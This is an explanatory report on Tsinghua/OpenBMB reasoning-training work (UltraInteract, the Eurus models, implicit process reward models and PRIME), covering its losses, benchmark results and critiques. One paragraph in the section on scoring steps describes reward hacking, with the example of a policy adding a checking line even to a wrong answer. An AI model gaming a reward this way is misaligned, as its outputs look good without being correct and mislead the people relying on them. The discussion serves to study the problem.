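# UltraInteract, the Eurus models and PRIME: reward-based training for reasoning from Tsinghua and OpenBMB, 2024 to 2026

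## The researchers and the training ideas they started from

UltraInteract is a dataset, Eurus is a family of language models, and PRIME is a reinforcement learning method. All three come from work on training language models to reason through problems in mathematics and programming. A group centred on Tsinghua University in Beijing published them between April 2024 and early 2025, along with the implicit process reward model, the idea that led from the first Eurus models to PRIME. The work drew attention mainly for what it achieved with little data. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, a 7-billion-parameter model that averaged 43.9% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had tuned from the same base model with about ten times the data, averaged 34.6%. PRIME also gives a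 reward to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a solution, although it checks only the final answer.

### The people and the institutions

The lead authors, Ganqu Cui and Lifan Yuan, both changed institution between the first Eurus release and PRIME. Cui did a doctorate under Zhiyuan Liu in Tsinghua's natural language processing laboratory, THUNLP, and joined Shanghai AI Laboratory as a research scientist in July 2024. Yuan had also worked with Liu at THUNLP, and started a PhD under Hao Peng at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign that autumn. The senior researchers who recur on the papers are Ning Ding, Liu and Maosong Sun at Tsinghua, Peng at Illinois, and Bowen Zhou, who by the time of PRIME listed both Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua.

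Discussions of this work also often mention OpenBMB and ModelBest. OpenBMB, short for Open Lab for Big Model Base, is an open-source community that publishes models and training tools. On GitHub, it names ModelBest and TsinghuaNLP as its founders. The *About Us* page in the documentation of one of its toolkits also credits Tsinghua, but alongside the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence rather than ModelBest, and lists Liu as manager.

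The company ModelBest grew out of the same Tsinghua laboratory in August 2022, and Liu is its co-founder and chief scientist, according to 智东西's *中国最大端侧模型独角兽，启动IPO* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's preparations to list on the stock market. Its main product is MiniCPM, a series of models small enough to run on phones and in cars. Investors valued the company at more than 20 billion yuan in 2026.

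ModelBest's tie to the research is narrower than the shared names suggest. OpenBMB hosts the Eurus code. The conference version of the Eurus paper, *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2025), has sixteen authors, one of whom, Hanbin Wang, lists ModelBest alongside Peking University. The PRIME paper lists no ModelBest affiliation, and its code sits under a separate GitHub organisation, PRIME-RL. Affiliations can understate a connection, though, since Liu lists only Tsinghua on both papers despite his post at ModelBest.

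### UltraFeedback

The group had already built an influential training dataset, *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). They sampled answers to each of 63,967 instructions from four models picked at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. These scores produced 340,025 comparisons between a better and a worse answer to the same instruction. Averaged over four test sets, a scoring model trained on these comparisons and existing public datasets picked the human-preferred answer 71.0% of the time, compared with 66.8% for one trained on UltraFeedback alone.

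The group later used all of those comparisons to train Eurus. But the comparisons record GPT-4's opinion, and it is hard to do much better than somebody's opinion when judging open-ended conversation. A mathematics problem, however, has an answer that a program can compare with the model's, and the rest of the group's work relies on that difference.

### Right answers, wrong answers and a score

Yuan and colleagues illustrate their data with a classroom problem simple enough to use throughout this report. Some children have 7 books each, the teacher brings 8 more, and together they have 78 books. How many children are there? Solving 7x + 8 = 78 gives 10. A good solution subtracts 8 from 78 to get 70 and then divides by 7, while a bad one adds the 8 to get 86 and ends with about 12.3 children.

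Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given correct answers. It adjusts the model's weights so that each token of the good solution becomes more probable after the tokens before it. SFT usually comes first, because it gives later stages a model that can at least attempt the problem. Its weakness is that it uses only good examples, so the model gets no signal that adding the 8 is a mistake.

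A preference pair supplies that information. It consists of two responses to the same problem, one chosen (here, the solution that ends at 10) and one rejected (the solution that ends at 12.3). In chat data, a human or GPT-4 chooses the better response, while in mathematics the responses are checked against the known answer.

One use for such pairs is to train a reward model, which takes a problem and a response and returns a number. Typically it is a language model with one extra layer on top that outputs the score. The standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into the probability that the chosen response is the better one. If $x$ is the problem, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one, then

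$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training raises this probability across all the pairs. Suppose the good solution scores 2 and the bad one 0: the model then gives the good one an 88% chance of being better. Scores of 102 and 100 would give exactly the same 88%, since only the difference enters the formula. That looks like a technicality, but it became a practical matter for the Eurus models.

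### The log-ratio reward and DPO

Once there is a reward model, the obvious next move is to train the policy model (the language model that produces the answers) to score well on it. Trainers rarely chase the score alone. They also penalise the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy as it stood after SFT. In symbols, they maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

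where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, KL a measure of how far apart their probabilities are, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known fact about this objective, which is that its best possible policy has an exact formula:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

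The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies up the responses with high reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the result so that the probabilities add to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. Now take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

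The awkward term depends only on the problem, not on the response. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same problem, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the log-ratio reward:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

A response's reward is positive if the trained model (with weights $\theta$) gives it a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative if the probability is lower. If training makes the good classroom solution four times as probable as it was and the bad one half as probable, the rewards are about 0.069 and −0.035 with $\beta$ at 0.05, the value the group later used for its reward models. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, for any reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model, some log-ratio gives the same preferences.

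Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) puts the log-ratio into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy on it directly, with no separate reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $r_\theta$ is the log-ratio reward.

Each update pushes up the probability of the chosen response and pushes down that of the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the current log-ratios rank the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting. Their experiments covered sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, but not mathematics. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can keep falling while the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one loses probability faster.

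A language model's probability for a whole response is the product of its probabilities for each token in turn. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the log-ratio reward splits into one term per token. The implicit process reward model depends on this property, which DPO does not use.

### Learning from rollouts

Basic DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, while in reinforcement learning the policy generates its own attempts, called rollouts, and learns from their results. For example, the policy might attempt the classroom problem four times. One rollout solves it correctly and gets 10. Another divides 78 by 7, rounds to 11, subtracts one "for the teacher" and also gets 10. The other two get 11 and 12.3. An outcome verifier, here a rule that compares the final answer with the known one, gives the first two rollouts a reward of 1 and the others 0.

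The next step is to calculate each rollout's advantage, which measures how good its result is relative to what the policy normally achieves. RLOO, the variant that PRIME builds on, subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts from each rollout's reward. Here, that gives +2/3 for each success and −2/3 for each failure. Training then makes every token of the first two rollouts more probable and every token of the other two less probable.

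Giving every token in a rollout the same reward assigns credit wrongly. The nonsense about the teacher earns as much credit as the sound solution, and in the rollout that ended at 12.3, the correct opening line gets the same penalty as the slip that ruined it. Such errors partly average out over many thousands of problems, but Cui and colleagues argue in the PRIME paper that rewards given only at the end waste samples and fail to penalize bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. They argue that both problems grow as solutions get longer.

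### Scoring the steps

An outcome reward model (ORM) scores a whole response. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step or token, so it could in principle mark down "78 + 8 = 86" where it occurs. Some researchers score a step by whether it is correct, others by the chance of reaching the right answer from there. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the implicit process reward model, scores a step by how much it changes the expected outcome. If the policy had a 60% chance of solving the problem before it subtracted the 8 and a 90% chance after, the step is worth +0.3.

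Training an ordinary PRM requires a label for each step of a solution. People can write these labels, but this is slow and expensive. The common automatic method stops a solution after each step, has a model finish it several times, and counts how many of the continuations reach the right answer. With 10 steps and 8 continuations per step, labelling one solution takes 80 continuations, while an outcome label only requires comparing the final answer with the correct one. Yuan and colleagues, who reimplemented this method from an earlier system called Math-Shepherd, estimate that collecting step labels this way needs 38.8 times more computation than training an ORM.

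The resulting labels are not very good either. Suppose that 7 of 8 continuations succeed after "78 − 8 = 70", and that 1 of 8 succeeds after "78 + 8 = 86" because the model corrects the mistake. Soft labelling records the proportions, 0.875 and 0.125, which seems fair here. But on a harder problem, a weak model may fail all eight times from a correct step, which then gets a 0. Hard labelling gives a 1 to any step from which at least one continuation succeeds, so the mistaken addition gets the same label as the correct subtraction.

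*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) still describes precise step labels as hard to obtain, as earlier papers did, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) has a separate category for methods that try to do without them.

Paying for the labels once isn't enough because of reward hacking, in which a policy raises the reward model's score without giving better answers. Policies drift towards this during training without anyone intending it. If most of the correct solutions in the training data ended with a line checking the result, a reward model might come to favour checking lines, and the policy would soon add one even to an impossible answer such as 12.3 children. Scoring each step gives the policy another way to raise its score. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of the field, the usual practice of summing rewards over later steps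 amplifies the PRM's errors, and the policy can exploit steps that score too highly.

The penalty for moving away from the reference model slows this down by keeping the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Cui and colleagues argue that a fixed reward model will eventually fail anyway, and that the remedy is to keep retraining it on the policy's latest rollouts. An ordinary PRM needs new step labels each time it is retrained. In each round, PRIME samples 4 rollouts for each of 256 problems, or 1,024 rollouts. If each rollout had 10 steps, labelling them by the continuation method would take another 81,920 samples per round.

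## UltraInteract and the first Eurus models, 2024

The group trained its first reasoning models without reinforcement learning and avoided the cost of labeling each step by checking only final answers. In April 2024 Yuan and colleagues released UltraInteract, a fixed dataset of right and wrong solutions, and the Eurus models, which were trained on it first by SFT and then on preference pairs. SFT worked well, but DPO, by then a common way to learn from pairs, made the models worse. The group's explanation for this led to a new loss for its reward model.

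### How a preference tree grows

Yuan and colleagues took their problems from twelve existing datasets in mathematics, programming and logic. They describe these as problems that GPT-3.5 Turbo fails to solve, although according to their appendix they kept every problem in GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). Almost all the problems come with a known answer or tests. The exception is a coding dataset whose solutions GPT-4 Turbo had to judge, and they left it out of the preference pairs.

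The worked example for UltraInteract is a classroom problem. An actor model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, writes numbered steps of reasoning and then Python code. On the first try, the reasoning is sound and the code contains the right formula, (78 − 8) / 7. However, an earlier line multiplies x by 7 before x has a value, so the Python interpreter stops with an error. The actor receives the error message and a notice that its answer is wrong. GPT-4, which is given the correct answer, adds a critique that the reasoning is accurate but the code needs to define x first. On the second try, the actor removes the faulty line and the program prints the correct answer, 10.

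To turn this single trajectory into a tree, Yuan and colleagues collect one correct and one incorrect action (an attempt at a solution) at every turn. Incorrect actions are easy to get and come from one of four open models picked at random. For a correct one, they sample 20 attempts, and if all fail, they try again up to three times, moving to stronger models and finally to GPT-4 Turbo. If that fails too, they give the actor model the reference solution and ask it to write out the steps. For mathematics without code, they first mask the numbers in that solution so that the model can't simply copy the answer.

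A correct action ends its branch, so the tree grows only from incorrect ones. The interpreter and GPT-4 give feedback on the incorrect action, and the actor uses it to try again, which produces another pair. This continues for at most five turns.

One weakness of this recipe is that the right answers come largely from GPT models and the wrong ones from weaker open models, so they may differ partly in style. Yuan and colleagues discarded code with syntax errors to guard against models learning one such superficial difference.

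The finished dataset has 85,918 instructions, 219,819 pairs and 286,979 correct answers. It has fewer distinct problems than instructions because many mathematics problems appear twice, once with Python and once without. MATH, for example, supplies 7,474 instructions with Python and 7,471 without, from a training set of 7,500 problems. About 83% of the trajectories end after one turn.

The generated solutions helped. In an ablation on ten tests, the 7B model averaged 53.6 after SFT on UltraInteract plus general chat data. When Yuan and colleagues swapped in the source datasets' own reference solutions, the average fell to 44.0, and with the chat data alone it was 37.0. With UltraInteract alone, the average was 47.7, lower than with the mixed data mainly because the model became bad at following instructions.

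### Two versions of the paper, two sets of models

In the April 2024 version, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and CodeLlama-70B. Their best model, Eurus-70B-NCA (NCA is the preference method), solved 33.3% of LeetCode programming-contest problems in a test set and 32.6% of TheoremQA, a set of university-level science questions. It averaged 59.0 over twelve tests, compared with 57.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. According to the abstract, it beat existing open models on LeetCode and TheoremQA by more than 13.3 points. But in the paper's own results, DeepSeek-Coder-33B-Instruct scored 27.8% and 21.9%, so the leads were at most 5.5 and 10.7 points.

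The ICLR 2025 version keeps the Mistral model, drops CodeLlama, and adds models built on Llama-3-8B and Mixtral-8x22B. The largest, Eurux-8x22B-NCA, had the best average of these models at 63.6, above GPT-3.5 Turbo (57.0) and well below GPT-4 (74.8). Mistral's instruction-tuned version of the same base model averaged 61.2, so the gain from the Eurus recipe was modest at that size. The gain was much larger at 7B, where the Eurus model averaged 48.8 and Mistral's version averaged 28.5.

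The group published the Eurux weights under the Apache 2.0 licence and described the data mixture, but it released no training code, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Eurus* entry. Anyone wanting to check the preference results would have to reimplement the training.

### KTO, NCA and the trouble with DPO

After SFT, the group trained separate copies of each model with DPO, KTO and NCA, using the UltraInteract pairs and all of UltraFeedback. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between a pair's two rewards, while the KTO and NCA losses also depend on how high each reward is.

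Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, did without pairs altogether. Each answer simply carries a label, good or bad, and the loss for one answer is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \lambda_y\big[1 - \sigma\big(\pm(r_\theta(x,y) - z)\big)\big],$$

with a plus sign for good answers and a minus sign for bad ones. Here $\lambda_y$ is a weight, and $z$ is $\beta$ times an estimate of how far the policy has moved from the reference model overall. A good answer's reward has to rise relative to $z$ for the loss to fall. If the policy raises that reward by changing its behaviour wholesale, $z$ rises too and nothing improves. The curve also flattens far from $z$, so answers that look hopeless or already very easy have little influence.

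NCA comes from Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*. Yuan and Cui are among its authors, so its results are not independent of the Eurus work. The method trains the model to guess whether a single answer came from the ideal policy or from the reference model. For a pair, this gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\log\sigma(r_w) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-r_w) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-r_l),$$

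where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the log-ratio rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. The first term pushes the chosen reward up and the second pulls it down half as hard. They balance at $r_w = \log 2$, or about 0.69. So the chosen answer has a positive target of its own, whatever happens to the rejected one.

These are the averages over the twelve tests. "v1" is the original UltraInteract and "v2" is a later version that the group regenerated with open models.

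| Model and data | SFT | DPO | KTO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B, v1 | 46.5 | 44.5 | 48.8 | 48.1 |
| Llama-3-Eurus-8B, v1 | 46.6 | 42.4 | 49.4 | 49.6 |
| Eurus-70B, v1 | 57.1 | failed | 58.4 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3-Eurus-8B, v2 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.4 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-Eurus-8B, v1 + v2 | 50.6 | 51.0 | 52.2 | 50.8 |

With the original data, DPO lowered the 7B model's average score by two points and its LeetCode score from 20.0 to 8.3. The 8B model's average fell by more than four points. The 70B run failed as its rewards fell towards minus infinity.

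Yuan and colleagues then looked at the rewards during training. For Eurus-7B, the average reward of the chosen answers ended at −1.26 with DPO, 0.40 with KTO and 0.16 with NCA. At their $\beta$ of 0.1, this means DPO had made a typical correct answer about 300,000 times less probable than before, though over a 400-token solution that is a drop of only about 3% per token. KTO had made a typical correct answer about 55 times more probable, and NCA about five times.

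They hypothesize that this difference explains the scores. In conversation many replies are good, so it may not matter much if one good reply becomes less probable. A reasoning problem has far more wrong answers than right ones, so they argue that the reward of the correct answer should itself rise. They also suggest that the final value of this reward may be a proxy for performance, since the three rewards for Eurus-7B rank in the same order as the three scores.

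### Does the explanation hold?

The proxy idea is the weaker part. On Llama-3-Eurus-8B, the final chosen rewards were −2.7 for DPO, 1.07 for KTO and 0.33 for NCA, yet NCA scored slightly higher than KTO. It also beat KTO on the 70B model and on Eurux-8x22B. A positive reward may well be better than a very negative one, but these results are no evidence that 1.07 is better than 0.33.

The comparison also rests on few runs. Yuan and colleagues used a single $\beta$ and a single learning rate, 5e-7, for every method. That rate should have suited DPO, because Ethayarajh and colleagues give it as DPO's default for models of about this size and find that KTO usually works best at two to ten times DPO's rate. But they also warn that when the rate is too high, the rewards of both good and bad answers fall, which is what happened to DPO here. Chen and colleagues found that DPO can collapse under some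 settings where NCA does not. DPO might have done better with less aggressive settings, but Yuan and colleagues report no such run.

The data matter as well as the loss. When Yuan and colleagues cut the trees into single-turn pairs, DPO raised Llama-3-Eurus-8B's average to 47.1, slightly above its SFT score. DPO on v2 lowered the average by only 0.4 points, and DPO on v1 and v2 together raised it by 0.4. Scores on individual tasks changed much more. On v2, DPO lowered the score on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, by almost ten points, but raised the multi-turn mathematics score by 14. Llama models wrote more than half of the v2 answers, so perhaps these answers were already fairly likely under the Llama-3 policy and DPO disrupted it less. The group published no reward curves for the v2 runs, so it isn't known whether the chosen rewards stopped falling.

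Results from other groups support KTO better than they support the hypothesis behind it. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a Mistral-based model on UltraFeedback, which is mostly not mathematics, and its GSM8K score rose from 39.0 after SFT to 40.0 with DPO and 53.5 with KTO. Chen and colleagues trained on UltraInteract. With Mixtral-8x7B, DPO lowered the average on eight reasoning tests from 56.3 to 50.1, while NCA raised it to 57.9. With a Mistral-7B model that had not had SFT on UltraInteract, DPO raised the average from 24.5 to 25.5, and NCA raised it to 35.7.

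Later researchers confirmed that chosen answers often become less probable under DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and cite the Eurus paper among the works that had observed it. They reproduced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. In one test, training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same effect on held-out data. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) found that the chosen answer became slightly more probable before becoming less so, so the effect may depend on when training stops.

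*MaPPO* (2025) attributes one of several explanations to Rafailov and others. If the chosen answers are typical samples from the reference model, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over them equals minus a KL divergence, so it starts at zero and any change to the model makes it negative. This should roughly apply to Eurus, since SFT had already trained the models on UltraInteract's correct answers. But KTO and NCA ended with positive rewards on the same data, so the fall wasn't inevitable.

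Razin and colleagues argue instead that the more similar the model's internal representations of the two answers are, the more the probability of the chosen answer falls along with that of the rejected one. In their experiments, filtering out the most similar pairs worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. This explanation seems to fit mathematics well, since a right and a wrong solution may be identical up to a single mistake.

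They also point out that displacement does no harm if the lost probability goes to equally good answers. A correct solution to the classroom problem can be written in many ways, and a model could assign less probability to the one in the dataset while reaching the right answer, 10, more often. Yuan and colleagues measured how far the probability of the chosen answers fell but not where it went, so this part of the Eurus hypothesis still needs a test.

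Evidence on the remedy is mixed too. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that making better answers more probable does not consistently improve a model, though it measured how often a model's output wins a comparison, not whether the output solves a problem. *ChainPrune* (2026), a paper on shortening long reasoning, again links DPO's tendency to move both answers together to a decline in reasoning. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the fall as a known failure of DPO and gives NCA as a fix, with code for a standard training library.

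### Eurus-RM-7B

The group carried the hypothesis over to its reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, which it built from the 7B SFT model. On UltraInteract pairs its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(r_w - r_l) \;-\; \log\sigma(r_w) - \log\sigma(-r_l),$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are now the reward model's scores. The first term is Bradley–Terry. The other two are new, and they amount to ordinary classification, with positive scores for right answers and negative ones for wrong answers. Scores of 2 and 0 and scores of 102 and 100 both give a Bradley–Terry loss of 0.13, but the new terms add 0.82 in the first case and 100 in the second, because a wrong answer with a score of 100 is badly misclassified.

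On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, Eurus-RM-7B scored 87.0 on reasoning with the new terms and 77.5 without them. With the new terms but without Bradley–Terry, it scored 84.2. The group used only Bradley–Terry on chat data, and a separate experiment supports that choice. Adding the new terms while training on UltraFeedback lowered the score in every RewardBench category, with reasoning falling from 56.5 to 45.6.

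The gain is much smaller when the reward model is used to choose among sampled answers. Yuan and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem from Mistral-7B-Instruct and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. They compared this method with majority voting and with Starling-RM-34B, a reward model about five times larger. HumanEval and MBPP are tests of writing short Python programs.

| Percentage solved, choosing from 16 answers | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH |
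|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 40.9 | 37.1 | 52.8 | 16.8 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 45.7 | 40.4 | 56.5 | 7.7 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 47.0 | 43.9 | 57.3 | 17.3 |
| Eurus-RM-7B without the new terms | 50.0 | 42.1 | 56.3 | 16.9 |
| At least one answer correct | 92.7 | 58.6 | 80.4 | 35.5 |

Eurus-RM-7B beat the larger model on all four tests. But on MATH it was only half a point better than voting, and it left half of the solvable problems unsolved. The new terms added between 0.4 and 1.8 points on three tests and lowered the HumanEval score by three points.

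Eurus-RM-7B's scores for agreement with human judges need more caution. Its overall score on the AutoJ benchmark is 64.5 in the April 2024 paper and 80.7 in the ICLR version, while the other models' scores are the same in both. The ICLR text still describes GPT-4 as better on AutoJ's coding questions, although Eurus-RM-7B's score there rose from 67.5 in the April paper to 87.5 in the ICLR version, above GPT-4's 69.2.

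### Replacing the GPT models

For the ICLR version, Yuan and colleagues built UltraInteract v2 with answers from open models only, mainly Llama, Eurus and DeepSeek, because GPT models are expensive and their terms of use restrict what people may do with the output. UltraInteract v2 has fewer instructions (56,697) than the original but more correct answers (410,421).

Llama-3-Eurus-8B improved from 46.6 to 49.5 after SFT and to 51.4 after KTO, just above the 50.7 of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With both versions of the data, it reached 52.2. Meta's model remained far better at following instructions, scoring 81.9 to 47.7 on the IFEval test, so Eurus's overall lead comes from reasoning. The experiment shows that the recipe works without calling a GPT model, but GPT still influenced the data indirectly, because more than a quarter of the v2 answers came from Eurus models that had been trained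 on GPT's solutions in v1.

Later in 2024, the group sampled new solutions to UltraInteract's problems, marked each one right or wrong, and trained the implicit PRM on them.

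## How PRIME gets token-level rewards from final answers

PRIME's token rewards come from the implicit PRM, which Yuan and colleagues published in December 2024 and presented at ICML in 2025. They train an outcome reward model only on whether final answers are right, then use it to compute a reward for each token. This works because the model's score is a log-ratio reward, which splits into one term per token.

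### From a score for the answer to a score for each token

Call the reward model $\pi_\phi$, to keep it apart from the policy $\pi_\theta$. After the first $t$ tokens of an answer, the log-ratio so far is

$$q_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_{\le t} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t} \mid x)},$$

and the reward for token $t$ is the change that it makes:

$$r_\phi(y_t) = q_t - q_{t-1} = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

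In the classroom problem, suppose a solution has reached "78" and $\beta$ is 0.05. If a minus sign has a probability of 0.6 under the reward model and 0.3 under the reference model, its reward is 0.05 × log 2, or +0.035. If a plus sign has a probability of 0.1 under the reward model and 0.4 under the reference model, its reward is −0.069.

Any log-ratio splits up like this, so the split alone doesn't show that the pieces mean anything. The paper's main proposition is that $q_t$ equals a kind of average of the final reward, taken over all the ways the reference model might finish the answer:

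$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\big[e^{\,r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

The proof is short. By definition, $e^{r_\phi/\beta}$ is the ratio $\pi_\phi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the whole answer, which is the ratio for the first $t$ tokens times the ratio for the continuation $z$. The first factor is the same for every continuation. The average of the second is

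$$\sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x, y_{\le t})\, \frac{\pi_\phi(z \mid x, y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x, y_{\le t})} = \sum_z \pi_\phi(z \mid x, y_{\le t}) = 1,$$

because the probabilities of all continuations sum to one. Only the first factor is left, and $\beta$ times its logarithm is $q_t$.

Yuan and colleagues call this soft average an "exact expectation" of the outcome reward, which is too strong. For given final rewards, it approaches the ordinary mean only as $\beta$ goes to infinity, and it approaches the maximum as $\beta$ goes to zero. Suppose half the continuations would get a reward of 0.1 and half −0.1. The ordinary mean is 0, while the soft average is 0.005 with $\beta$ at 1 and 0.066 with $\beta$ at 0.05. If only one continuation in ten gets 0.1, the mean is −0.08, but the soft average with $\beta$ at 0.05 is about −0.008. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the group's setting,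 a partial answer can therefore score fairly well because of a few good continuations.

The paper presents this as a strength because hard step labels overestimate a step's value and soft ones underestimate it, while $q_t$ lies between the two and so might be more accurate than either. However, a value between two wrong estimates can also be wrong. The identity also holds for any two language models, trained or not. It guarantees that the token scores are consistent with the model's own scores for whole answers, but not that those scores are good.

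### Choosing among sampled answers

The group took about 33,000 mathematics problems from UltraInteract, sampled eight solutions to each from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and trained implicit PRMs with four losses: DPO, KTO, NCA and cross-entropy. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, doesn't require paired solutions, and PRIME later adopted it.

They tested the PRMs by best-of-N on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Three models wrote the candidate answers: a Mistral 7B model and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, which solve 9.6%, 44.6% and 63.2% of the problems in one attempt. Each PRM scored every answer by its lowest-scoring step and chose among 4, 16 or 64 candidates. The averages below cover all nine combinations of model and number of candidates. The last column shows how well each model solves MATH-500 when it writes the answers itself.

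| Scoring model | Best-of-N average | As a solver |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit PRM, DPO loss | 50.4 | 25.8 |
| Implicit PRM, NCA loss | 49.4 | 35.6 |
| Implicit PRM, cross-entropy loss | 48.4 | 28.6 |
| Implicit PRM, KTO loss | 45.7 | 46.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no further training | 45.8 | 45.2 |
| Math-Shepherd, the group's reimplementation | 47.8 | – |
| Best off-the-shelf PRMs (two from RLHFlow) | 49.1 | – |

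DPO, which had made the Eurus policies worse, produced the best reward model and the worst solver, while KTO did the reverse. This fits the earlier explanation of why DPO hurt the policies, because a model can still rank answers well when right and wrong ones have both become less probable.

The cross-entropy version beat the Math-Shepherd reimplementation by only 0.6 points, and it did worse than majority voting unless the group combined the two. With the 70B Llama, its score fell from 70.6% with four candidate answers to 67.2% with 64. Ranking answers by the Llama model's probabilities alone, with no reward training or reference model, gave 45.8, so training added at most 4.6 points, and nothing with KTO.

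The clearer gain is in compute. The implicit PRM beats the Math-Shepherd baseline with a 38-fold saving in the computation needed to collect data and train the model. The abstract describes this as less than 1/38 of the "training data", but the two methods used the same problems and responses. Some of the saving is lost at inference, because scoring requires both the reward model and the reference model. Best-of-N took about 50% more compute in total than with an ordinary PRM when the Mistral model wrote the answers, and about 10% more with the 70B Llama. However, dropping the reference model from both training and scoring barely changed the DPO version's accuracy.

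The group also tried adding step labels from its Math-Shepherd reimplementation, but this brought no improvement. Yuan and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show step labels are useless, since their labels were noisy and a better training method might have made use of them.

### Finding the wrong step

Best-of-N measures how well a PRM picks right answers, which it can do without identifying where a solution goes wrong. *ProcessBench* (2024) directly tests whether a model can find the earliest wrong step in a solution, or recognise that there isn't one, using 3,400 solutions labelled by people.

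Alibaba's Qwen team ran this test on EurusPRM-Stage1 and EurusPRM-Stage2, two 7B implicit PRMs from the PRIME group. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gives results for the 521 ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. The two models found the error in 23.5% and 27.4% of cases, averaged over four problem sets. One set has only seven cases, and with all 521 pooled, both models found about 21%. The official Math-Shepherd model averaged 13.9%, a Qwen model trained on human step labels 38.2%, and the Qwen team's own 7B PRM 53.9%. The implicit PRMs therefore did better than Math-Shepherd, the method they were meant to replace, but much worse than models trained on more careful labels.

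In more than 40% of responses, the EurusPRM models also gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer. Two PRMs trained on explicit step labels showed the same pattern. The Qwen team takes this pattern as a sign that a PRM is really scoring outcomes.

Independent results on best-of-8 conflict. In the Qwen team's test, the EurusPRM models averaged 61.6% and 62.0%, below every other PRM and below majority voting at 66.2%. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used the same model to write the answers but fewer test sets, and reported 68.3% and 69.2%, against 68.7% for majority voting. On MATH alone, the Stage1 model scored 83.0% in one study and 86.0% in the other, so the choice of test sets doesn't fully explain the conflict. The Qwen team multiplied the step scores together, which makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is correct. Implicit rewards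 aren't such probabilities, so multiplying them may have put the EurusPRM models at a disadvantage.

Other tests provide less evidence. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 25 models on nine kinds of reasoning error but did not include EurusPRM. Researchers have kept looking for ways to avoid step annotation, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* lists several, including FreePRM, which derives provisional step labels from the final outcome. But *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a PRM trained on pseudo-labels did very badly on ProcessBench, and concludes that real step annotations remain particularly important for finding errors.

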